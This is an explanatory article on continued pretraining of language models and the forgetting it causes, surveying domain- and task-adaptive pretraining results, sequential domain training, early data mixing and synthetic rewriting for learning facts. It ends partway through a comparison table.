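# Continued pretraining of language models and the forgetting it causes

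## What is continued pretraining, and when has a model forgotten something?

Continued pretraining means further training an already trained language model on raw text, with the same text-prediction objective as before. Developers use it to teach a model a field such as biomedicine or law (domain-adaptive pretraining), to fit it to the unlabelled text of one task (task-adaptive pretraining), to add a language, or to bring in newer material. The base model is the model before such an update. An update usually makes the model better at text like the new text, but often makes it worse at things it handled well before. Researchers call this decline forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is sudden and severe.

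### How a language model trains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Vocabulary size can differ even within a family of models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the smallest with a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the others with 250,624. The smallest model therefore splits the same passage into more tokens.

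The model's predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it: about one billion of them in the smallest K2-Horizon model and 379 billion in the largest. Training moves these numbers in small steps. At each step the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures the error, and computes the gradient, which is the direction in the space of weights that would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

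θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error on the batch, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Most developers use a refinement called AdamW, which also rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. K2-Horizon, a model with 32 billion weights, was pretrained for 1.1 million steps on batches of about 20 million tokens. The rule uses only the error on the current batch, so if that batch holds no old text, nothing in the step protects the model's performance on old text.

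Developers usually start the learning rate near zero, raise it over the first few thousand steps, and lower it later in the run. The initial rise, called the warm-up, makes training more stable. The smallest K2-Horizon model follows a common pattern, with 3,000 steps of warm-up out of 600,000 and then a decline along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak rate. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes an alternative, the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, often while training on the best data. Most released models have already had their learning rate lowered, so anyone who trains them further must choose between continuing at the low final rate and raising it again, which is called re-warming.

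During a run, the program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps so that it could go back if training went wrong, and kept roughly one every 5,000 steps long term for evaluation. A base model is itself a checkpoint from which someone can continue training.

### Loss, nats and perplexity

The error that training reduces is the loss. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1/8 costs ln 8 = 2.08 nats. One given 1/16 costs 2.77 nats. Every halving of the probability adds 0.69, and a token predicted with certainty costs nothing. For a text of T tokens the loss is the average, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of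 methods for updating language models, write as

L = −(1/T) Σ ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. If a text consisted of just the two tokens above, its loss would be 2.43 nats.

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.08 nats is a perplexity of 8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The two-token text has a perplexity of 11.3. Small differences in loss are larger than they look, since an extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10 percent whatever the starting point. Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way, which is normally true of a model before and after an update.

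### The stages of a present-day model

Today's language models are trained in several stages. The first, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, often with much longer documents. Supervised finetuning then trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. Developers call the last two stages post-training.

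*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the token counts for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, and the K2 Team gives its own:

| Model | Pretraining | Mid-training and long-context training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised finetuning only) |

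The middle figure for Olmo 3 combines two steps that *Olmo 3* (2025) lists separately: 100 billion tokens of mid-training and 50 billion tokens of training for longer contexts. Pretraining accounts for most of the total in every row. For the preceding generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts it at 90 to 95 percent of the computation used to train the base model.

Continued pretraining has no single place in this sequence. In the broad sense it includes mid-training, because a trained model continues to predict raw text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the limiting case of mid-training in which the new mixture contains no general text. The paper adds that in practice the two differ mainly in how far the new text departs from the old (the distribution shift) and in the training schedule.

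The update can also come from a different company. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, took Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and continued its pretraining on a large mixture of data, mostly code. It then did a short round of supervised finetuning, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a test of whether the extra pretraining helped. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on Cursor's own code later earned higher rewards.

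Loss does not always reliably predict how well a model will perform after post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised one Nemotron model's score from 60.7 to 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with identical finetuning afterwards. But the model's developers found that measurements of the base model did not reliably predict results after post-training, so they judged each recipe by short finetuning runs instead.

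The most obvious reason not to retrain from scratch on old and new text together is cost, since pretraining accounts for so much of it. Chen and colleagues add that full retraining is impractical for frequent updates. An outside developer such as Cursor also doesn't normally have the original data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) aimed to match the results of retraining on all the data. They observed that simply continuing to train on new data tends to fall far short of this, because the model adapts poorly, forgets, or both. When they re-warmed the learning rate, decayed it again and mixed in some old data, their updated models of 405 million and 10 billion weights matched the retrained ones on final loss and average test scores, using a fraction of the computation. The K2 Team has since used the same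 re-warming and decay at the start of mid-training for its larger models, up to the one with 375 billion weights, though without a retrained model for comparison.

### Measuring learning and forgetting

Since loss applies to any text, the same quantity can serve for what an update adds and what it destroys. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, define the two as

learning = L_before(new text) − L_after(new text)

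forgetting = average over the old domains of [L_after(old text) − L_before(old text)]

with all losses taken on held-out text, meaning text that the update did not train on. Suppose an update to a general model lowers its loss on court rulings from 2.77 to 2.08 nats and raises its loss on news from 2.08 to 2.30. It has learned 0.69 nats and forgotten 0.22; on news, its perplexity has gone from 8 to 10. Forgetting can also come out negative, when new text happens to improve the model on old material.

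Han and colleagues applied these formulas to Pythia-410M, a small open model, after training it on 40 million tokens of a new domain with no old text mixed in. Forgetting was 0.043 nats for mathematics, 0.080 for code and 0.657 for Korean, which correspond to increases of about 4, 8 and 93 percent in perplexity on the old material. The comparison is slightly uneven because each run had its own learning rate and its old material left out the domain of the update, but these differences are too small to explain a gap this large.

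The result depends on which old text one measures. Han and colleagues could sample Pythia's training data directly because they are public, but had to use stand-ins for Qwen's, which are not. An average over domains can also hide a large amount of forgetting in one of them. Loss is only a proxy for the abilities people care about, so some researchers measure forgetting with test scores. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the hardware language Verilog and measured forgetting by its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Loss can rise without test scores falling, because a model can assign a lower probability to many correct tokens than it did before and still pick the right answer.

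A network must be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to keep the old, and these requirements often conflict. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off. It makes a single training run hard to judge, since a method that forgets little may have learned little. Researchers therefore repeat a method's training at different settings and plot each run as a point, with learning on the horizontal axis and forgetting on the vertical one. The runs that no other run beats on both counts form the method's learning-forgetting frontier, which shows the least forgetting the method achieves for a given amount of learning. A method is better wherever its frontier is lower, and if two frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much the model has to learn. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such frontiers to compare its way of mixing in old data with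 fixed mixtures and with merging the weights of several models.

A model can learn new material without forgetting old material. Marek and colleagues trained two small models mostly on English and then taught them Spanish, while penalizing any change in their predictions for text the models had generated themselves. The model that had seen only 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The model that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English whenever its Spanish improved. Marek and colleagues argue that this trade-off appears when a model has little spare capacity, or when nothing in the training objective refers to the old material. Their models had only a few million weights, so the results don't establish whether today's large models face the same trade-off.

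### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, until it knew them all, and then on the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 percent within five rounds of practice on the new ones, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. French attributed the difference to the single set of shared weights in such networks, which also lets them generalise. McCloskey and Cohen found no such collapse when the network practised old and new material together.

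French also describes early studies in which other researchers measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost. Relearning was often very quick, even when the network had failed every direct test, so some of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Later work found cases where it had not survived. A failed test alone therefore does not establish whether the knowledge is gone or still in the weights.

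The best-known early remedy for deep networks is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed at DeepMind. A large network has many settings of its weights that solve a task equally well, so a solution to a new task B probably exists close to the solution for the old task A. The method looks for it there by adding a penalty to the loss:

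L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

The sum runs over all weights. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, aᵢ is its value after training on task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the loss on task A would rise if that weight changed. The penalty therefore pulls each weight toward its old value, and the pull is strong only for weights that matter to task A.

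Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this penalty on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the next one properly, whereas varying the strength from weight to weight allowed both. On ten Atari games, ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one, while agents trained with the penalty learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and confirmed the large drop in forgetting, along with slightly slower learning of new tasks. Neither group worked on language models, whose old task is predicting trillions of tokens of mixed text.

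The main alternative is replay, which mixes old training data, or a substitute such as text sampled from the model itself, into the new training data. Each gradient step then reduces the loss on both. The idea goes back to McCloskey and Cohen's observation about practising old and new material together.

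## What do domain-adaptive and task-adaptive pretraining gain?

Developers accept some forgetting because they expect the new text to make the model better at the tasks they want it to do. The best-known evidence that it does comes from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), which studied RoBERTa, a language model with a few hundred million weights that people used mainly to classify text. RoBERTa learned to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides, whereas today's chat models predict the next token.

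### The 2020 experiments

Gururangan and colleagues tested domain-adaptive pretraining by continuing RoBERTa's training on biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), computer science papers (8.10 billion), news articles (6.66 billion) and Amazon reviews (2.11 billion). Each run took 12,500 steps, roughly one pass through the text. For task-adaptive pretraining, they used only the training texts of a single classification task, without the labels. These sets ranged from about 500 to 115,000 texts, and the model went through them 100 times with different words hidden each time.

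They then finetuned every version on the task's labelled examples and compared it with a RoBERTa model that had no extra pretraining. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The last column is a control in which the extra pretraining used text from a domain unrelated to the task.

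| Task | What the model must identify | No extra pretraining | Domain text | Task text | Domain, then task text | Unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | relation of a chemical to a protein | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RCT | role of a sentence in a medical abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| ACL-ARC | purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
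| SciERC | relation between scientific terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| HyperPartisan | partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| AGNews | topic of a news story | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness | helpful product reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Continued pretraining on domain text raised the score on seven of the eight tasks, and continued pretraining on task text raised it on all eight. On five tasks, the small task set raised the score more than billions of tokens of domain text did. Training on domain text and then task text gave the best score on every task except HyperPartisan.

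The gains from domain text were largest in computer science and biomedicine. Gururangan and colleagues had expected this after comparing the 10,000 most frequent words in each domain. News and reviews shared much of their vocabulary with RoBERTa's original training text, while papers in the two scientific fields shared far less. The original text already included news. After further training on news, RoBERTa's loss on unseen news articles rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16, and its score on AGNews did not change.

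Domain text raises scores by an average of 2.8 points across eight tasks, but more than half of that average comes from ACL-ARC, whose test set has only 139 examples. The average gain on the other seven tasks is 1.4 points. On ACL-ARC the gain was 12 points, but the unadapted model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs. On the development sets, domain text added just 1.9 points on ACL-ARC and lowered the HyperPartisan score from 84.0 to 79.1. Dery, Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Should We Be Pre-training?*, later finetuned the same released models ten times each and got 66.0 on ACL-ARC without domain text and 72.5 with it. The ACL-ARC gain is therefore probably real, but about half as large as first reported.

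### What the extra text costs

Task-adaptive pretraining takes much less compute and data than domain-adaptive pretraining. Gururangan and colleagues compared the two on a version of the RCT task cut down to 500 labelled examples. Task-adaptive pretraining on those 500 texts took about 200 steps and 80 kilobytes, and raised the score from 79.3 to 79.8. Domain-adaptive pretraining took 12,500 steps and 47 gigabytes, and raised it to 82.5. However, a domain model can serve many tasks, so its pretraining doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

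They also tried an intermediate option for tasks with little text of their own. A small, fast model that ignores word order mapped the task's sentences and a million domain sentences to points in a common space. They then added the nearest domain sentences for each task sentence to the task text. The RCT score reached 80.8 with 50 neighbours per sentence and 81.7 with 500. On ACL-ARC, pretraining with 500 neighbours did as well as pretraining on the whole domain (75.5 against 75.4). The 500-neighbour RCT run needed only 24 megabytes of text, though it still took 9,000 steps.

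Training on unlabelled text that the task's creators had collected worked even better. About 180,000 such texts gave 83.4 on the reduced RCT task, compared with 83.0 for full domain training followed by task training. Their relevance to the task made up for the much smaller amount of text.

### Early signs of harm

The control column shows that more training does not help by itself. Pretraining on an unrelated domain made the model worse on five tasks than no extra pretraining, and made no difference on one. It improved results only on the two computer science tasks, for which the unrelated text was news.

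Continued pretraining on one task's text could lower a model's score on another task, even in the same field. Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the unlabelled text of RCT and then finetuned it for ChemProt, another biomedical task. It scored 80.4, compared with 82.6 after training on ChemProt's own text and 81.9 with no extra pretraining. The reverse swap lowered the RCT score by 0.6 points, and similar swaps between the two computer science tasks lowered their scores by 3.3 and 0.2 points.

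An appendix to the paper contains more direct evidence of forgetting. RoBERTa's original training collection was not public, so the researchers measured the loss on hidden tokens in text from similar sources. Before the updates, the loss was 1.19.

| Domain of the update | Loss on that domain, before and after | Loss on text like the original, after |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 → 0.99 | 1.63 |
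| Computer science papers | 1.63 → 1.34 | 1.82 |
| News | 1.08 → 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 → 1.93 | 2.07 |

By the definitions given earlier, the biomedical model learned 0.33 nats and forgot 0.44, and the reviews model learned 0.17 and forgot 0.88. In all four cases the model lost more on general text than it gained on the domain. The classification scores did not measure this loss, because each model was tested on a task from its new domain. The loss hardly matters for a single classifier, but it matters a great deal for a general assistant, which must stay good at everything else.

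### Should training aim at the task directly?

Dery and colleagues objected to the whole procedure. In most practical cases the developer already knows which task the model is for, yet continued pretraining makes no use of the task's labels. The developer has to guess which text will help, in what order to use it and when to stop. They proposed training on the task and the raw text at the same time, by minimizing a weighted sum:

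L_total = w* L_task + Σ wᵢ Lᵢ

L_task is the error on the labelled examples, each Lᵢ is the loss on one body of raw text, and the weights add up to one. The simpler version keeps all the weights equal. The other version adjusts them during training, raising the weight of a body of text when a step that reduces the loss on that text would also reduce the error on held-out task examples.

They tested this on three of the 2020 tasks, again with RoBERTa. When the only raw text was the task's own, joint training with equal weights beat task-adaptive pretraining by 2.7 points on ACL-ARC, 1.3 on SciERC and 2.1 on ChemProt. They then added a small amount of domain text, ten times the size of the task's training set:

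| Task | Domain, then task text (small domain sample) | Joint training, equal weights (same sample) | Domain, then task text (all domain text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC | 69.1 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| SciERC | 77.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| ChemProt | 78.2 | 83.8 | 87.2 |

With the same small sample, joint training did better on every task, although the difference on ACL-ARC was not statistically significant. With about a thousand times as much domain text, the ordinary sequence did better than joint training on ACL-ARC and clearly better on ChemProt. The objection to separate pretraining therefore holds when domain text or computing power is scarce. Whether it holds when both are plentiful is unsettled, because Dery and colleagues did not report joint training on the full domain text. Joint training also produces a model for one known task, so it is less useful to a developer who wants a model for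 a whole field.

### Do the gains hold for newer models?

RoBERTa was trained on 160 gigabytes of text. Recent models were trained on trillions of tokens, which may well include the court rulings or medical papers that a specialist would add. The fair test is to compare a domain-trained model with its own base model, and the results vary by field and type of model.

The closest repeat of the 2020 work is in law. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach, 2026) continued the pretraining of ModernBERT, a recent model of RoBERTa's type trained on 2 trillion tokens, on 8.3 million US court opinions. The smaller of two versions improved from 65.3 to 67.5 at sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject, and from 74.8 to 76.1 on a multiple-choice test of what a cited case decided. The share of searches with the right passage in the first ten results rose from 70.6 to 71.5 percent in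 a test built on citations, and from 2.6 to 5.3 percent in one built on bar exam questions. These gains of one to three points are about as large as those from the first generation of such models, even though ModernBERT's original training set was far larger.

Letting the unadapted ModernBERT read up to 8,192 tokens of an opinion, instead of 512, added 8.5 points on the Supreme Court task, nearly four times the gain from legal pretraining. On Stammbach's fill-in-the-blank test of legal vocabulary, the larger adapted model, whose new training text was all American, improved on US terms but got worse on European Court of Human Rights terms.

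On another legal task, legal pretraining had no clear benefit. *EURO-5K* (2026) tests how well models find reporting obligations in EU law. Legal-BERT, an older legal model, scored 88.3 percent against 86.5 for ordinary BERT, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Saul, a legal version of the 7-billion-weight Mistral, differed from Mistral by 0.3 points, also within the noise. The general-purpose Llama with 8 billion weights beat both Saul and Mistral by 2 to 3 points, so the choice of base model mattered more here than legal training did. Llama differs from them in design and training data as well as size, so the result does not isolate the effect of scale.

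The most careful comparison is in medicine, and it found little benefit. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared each of ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the Llama or Mistral model it was built from. Results depend on how a question is laid out and which worked examples come before it, so the researchers chose the best prompt separately for each model, using questions kept out of the test. They counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant.

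With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model won 26.7 percent of comparisons on questions about clinical notes, tied 16.7 percent and lost 56.7 percent. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and Lipton, 2024), an earlier and smaller study of seven medical models, found 12.1 percent wins, 49.8 percent ties and 38.2 percent losses across its medical question sets. When the larger study also finetuned both models of each pair on every task's training set, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on exam-style knowledge questions, but no higher on questions about clinical notes.

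According to the larger study, the developers of these models may have reported better results because several never compared their model with its base and none tested whether the differences were significant. Using a single fixed prompt for every model could also have made medical training look more useful than it was. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the training added little because the general models already contained much of the medical knowledge, perhaps from the same articles. For clinical notes, another likely reason is that much of the added text came from published research, which may not have resembled notes full of abbreviations, jargon and broken grammar. The study does not isolate the effect of training on raw text, because some of the ten models were also trained on question sets and instructions. It also covers only Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Mistral, all from 2023 and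 2024.

The recent evidence for finance covers only loss. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 400 million tokens of company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Loss on unseen filings fell throughout training, mostly within the first 200 million tokens, and loss on general text hardly changed. This is a much better balance between learning the new domain and forgetting general text than RoBERTa's, but the Llama models also trained on far less new text. Whether they became better at any financial task is unknown, and the medical results are a reason not to assume they did.

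Code is the clearest recent success. In Cursor's test, described earlier, extra pretraining on code improved the results of later reinforcement learning, and the training text was close to the work the company's product does. The studies together suggest that domain text still helps when the base model has seen little like it and when the text closely resembles the eventual task. Text does not help just because it comes from a well-known field such as medicine.

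### Many domains in a row

A model in long use may go through many updates, each on a different subject. Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, trained four sizes of GPT-2, a next-token model from 2019, on 159 domains one after another. The domains came from Wikipedia and scientific papers and totaled 6.6 billion tokens. Each model went through each domain only once.

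They compared two orders for training on the domains. In one, each domain was followed by the next most similar, starting with culture and ending with the sciences. The other was random. The table gives average perplexity across the domains (lower is better). "Just after" means each domain was tested when the model finished training on it, and "at the end" means it was tested after the model had trained on all 159 domains.

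| Model size | Original model | Trained separately on each domain | Similar order: just after | Similar order: at the end | Random order: just after | Random order: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 27.90 | 20.36 | 19.46 | 27.52 | 21.04 | 22.47 |
| 345 million | 21.54 | 18.58 | 16.58 | 20.11 | 16.84 | 19.01 |
| 774 million | 18.89 | 14.43 | 14.33 | 18.68 | 15.13 | 17.19 |
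| 1.5 billion | 17.36 | 12.43 | 12.28 | 15.29 | 13.89 | 15.24 |

When similar domains were next to each other in the training order, the model learned the current domain better than a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on that domain alone, presumably because training on the preceding domains had helped. But it later lost most of its improvement. The smallest model's perplexity improved by an average of 8.44 points per domain, and it had lost 8.06 of those points by the end of training. In random order, it improved by only 6.86 points but lost just 1.43. Random order gave the better final model at every size, though the difference was negligible for the largest.

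The similar order did help the model retain recent domains. On average, the model outperformed the original GPT-2 on domains up to about 30 steps back. Its performance on older domains got worse, especially when the sequence crossed from Wikipedia to scientific papers. In random order, both kinds of text recurred throughout training, which probably acted as unplanned replay. Even so, the model forgot domains from the later part of the random sequence faster than those it had learned earlier. Yıldız and colleagues interpret this as the model running out of capacity for new material.

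Larger models had lower perplexity throughout, but they did not consistently forget less. When the training domains were ordered by similarity, the 774-million-weight model lost about 95 percent of what it had gained, as much as the smallest model, while the 345-million-weight model lost 71 percent and the largest lost 59 percent. The smallest model's perplexity rose and fell the most. The abstract of a version presented in 2026, *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, repeats that small models both learn and forget the most and that random order gives a better final result.

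The average also obscures the fact that the gains came mostly from the scientific papers. On some Wikipedia domains, the loss on unseen text rose during training on that same domain, much as RoBERTa's had on news. Results on separate tests also depended on the subject. The 345-million-weight model got worse at arithmetic while training on Wikipedia and recovered while training on scientific papers, and its general knowledge mostly showed the opposite pattern. Yıldız and colleagues tried only one random order, and all their models are tiny by current standards.

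### Is a separate later phase the right place for domain text?

All of these updates began after pretraining ended. A developer who controls the whole training run can instead mix the domain text into pretraining from the start, then finetune on it again.

Mixing domain text into pretraining can produce a better domain model. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) cite experiments from the same year that found an immediate gain over finetuning alone. The experimenters pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly web text. Up to 5 percent of the tokens came from a specialist collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each collection had only about 300 million tokens, so a model trained at 5 percent saw its collection about 33 times. They then finetuned every model on the same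 collection until its loss on unseen text from the domain stopped falling.

Mixing the domain collection into pretraining lowered the final loss by up to 2.0 percent for music, 1.5 percent for proofs and 0.8 percent for chemistry, compared with using the collection only in finetuning. These differences are small, but achieving them by other means takes much more compute. For music, the model with early mixing reached the standard model's best loss with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. For proofs, a model with one billion weights and early mixing did better than a standard one with three billion. The models with early mixing also forgot less general text during finetuning, because they had less left to learn about the domain.

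The gain probably arises because a small data set is easy to overfit. After about five passes of finetuning, loss on the training text kept falling while loss on unseen text of the same kind began to rise. When the same text was mixed with general text, it could be repeated many more times before this happened. The best time to add domain text depends on how much there is. With 30 million tokens, it was better to add it only in the last tenth of pretraining, and with 3 million even that led to overfitting.

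Early mixing may also make what the model learns last longer. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that a model retains a domain better through later training on other data when domain text makes up a few percent of the pretraining mixture. In a closely matching experiment, Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, trained them further on music or instructions, and then finetuned them on a different subject, such as chemistry. Some of the models had already been trained on the music or instruction data once during pretraining, when it made up at most 3 percent of the total.

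After finetuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure to the music data had kept more of what they had learned from it. Tests run before the chemistry finetuning would not have shown this benefit, because all the models had trained on the music data until they stopped improving, and their losses on it were nearly equal.

Those models had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model saw each piece of music data exactly once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Saving all of it for the later phase gave the best music model at first, but splitting it between the two phases gave the best music model after finetuning on chemistry. The separate phase fits the model closely to the domain, and seeing some of the data earlier makes the model forget less of it during later finetuning.

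They explain this by mathematically analysing a simplified linear network. If pretraining includes data from the domain, the network develops some internal features that only that domain uses, and later training on other subjects doesn't change them. If the domain data is introduced only after pretraining, the network has to adapt features that it shares with other subjects, and the next round of training changes them again. Real language models are not linear, so this mechanism is possible but not demonstrated.

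At one billion weights, early mixing noticeably improved the balance between retaining the instruction data and learning the last subject, but only when the instruction data came from the newer and more varied of two sets. Feng and colleagues could only look for a correlation in a larger model, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, because nobody had varied its pretraining data. They finetuned it on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured forgetting on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction training. Consistent with the theory, examples that the base model had already found easy to predict were forgotten about four times less than unfamiliar ones on which the instruction-trained model did equally well.

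Most people who adapt a model cannot use any of this, because they start from a base model that someone else has finished training. They can only add a later phase, for which they choose the text, how much old data to mix back in, and the learning rate and length of training.

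## Can continued pretraining keep a model's facts up to date?

A model has no information about events later than its newest training text. Continued pretraining on newer documents may supply that information. It can teach the model the documents' vocabulary, layout and stock phrases, and it can also teach the model what they state, well enough to answer questions about it later. Loss falls in both cases, so a lower loss alone does not establish that the model can answer such questions.

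Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 directly on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. The trained model then did worse than the base model on multiple-choice questions about those texts when neither could see the text. The base model scored 39.5 percent, and guessing would give 25. Bad settings are an unlikely cause, because the researchers had tuned the number of passes and the amount of general text in the mixture. They suspect that heavy training on such narrow text harmed the model's general English, and that the books presented each fact in too few ways.

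### Why one wording is not enough

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording. They invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer, and trained two small models on biographies of 100,000 of them. The table shows the percentage of answers whose first token was correct, for biographies from the training set and for new biographies of the same people.

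| Biographies per person | Pythia-160M, seen text | Pythia-160M, new text | Qwen2.5-0.5B, seen text | Qwen2.5-0.5B, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95.8 | 15.4 | 96.2 | 13.8 |
| Five | 95.4 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Varying, five on average | 95.5 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 95.3 |

With one biography per person, the models could complete the sentence they had seen but mostly could not state the same fact in a different sentence. The last row suggests that the rewordings need not be spread evenly across people, although few people in that group had only one biography.

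Wang and colleagues explain this with a simplified, single-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer uses attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. In the simplified network, the score of a possible answer o is

score(o) = Σ aₛ yₒₛ

where the sum runs over the tokens s of the sentence, yₒₛ is how strongly token s supports answer o, and aₛ is the attention on that token. Their analysis predicts that training lowers the attention on tokens that occur with many different answers. If each person has one biography, the words around the name go with relatively few answers, so the network relies on them as well as on the name. Extra biographies put the same phrases next to many more people and answers. The phrases then say little about which answer is right, and attention moves to the name, which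 is the same in every wording. The two real models also paid more attention to names after training on several biographies per person. That fits the theory, though the derivation covers only the single-layer network.

Yang and colleagues also point to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B.

### Rewriting a few documents into many

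Widely known facts appear on the web in thousands of wordings, while a company's internal manual may state each fact once. Yang and colleagues proposed using a language model to generate the missing variety. In their method, EntiGraph, the model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. Then, for each pair or group of three, it writes a new text about how they relate in that document. The document stays in the prompt to discourage the model from making things up.

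GPT-4 Turbo turned the 1.3 million tokens of articles and books into 455 million tokens this way. Llama 3 trained on the synthetic text for two passes, with some general text mixed in, and its score rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. GPT-4 scored 51.3 percent without the books. Each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens added about the same number of points. Simple paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly, and Yang and colleagues stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

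EntiGraph adds no information that was not already in the documents. Yang and colleagues explain the gain by treating a document as a network of links between entities. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on the original may learn both links but not the connection from A to C. A synthetic text about A and C states it outright. In their mathematical model, the share of connections learned after t synthetic texts is approximately

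accuracy(t) ≈ p + C (1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share that the original documents state directly, and C is the further share that a reader could infer from them. Synthetic text covers some connections sooner than others, so μₖ is the fraction of connections that the model learns at rate aₖ. The curve rises steeply, then roughly logarithmically, and then levels off at p + C, because rewriting the documents can't add information they don't imply. The curve fits the measured accuracies well, but the measurements stop before the predicted plateau.

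In Active Reading, the main successor, the model generates its own study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline, writing a self-quiz or drawing an analogy, and then applies them to write training text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 4 billion words for each synthetic method and scoring each method by its percentage of correct answers.

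| Training text | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Questions on company filings |
|---|---|---|
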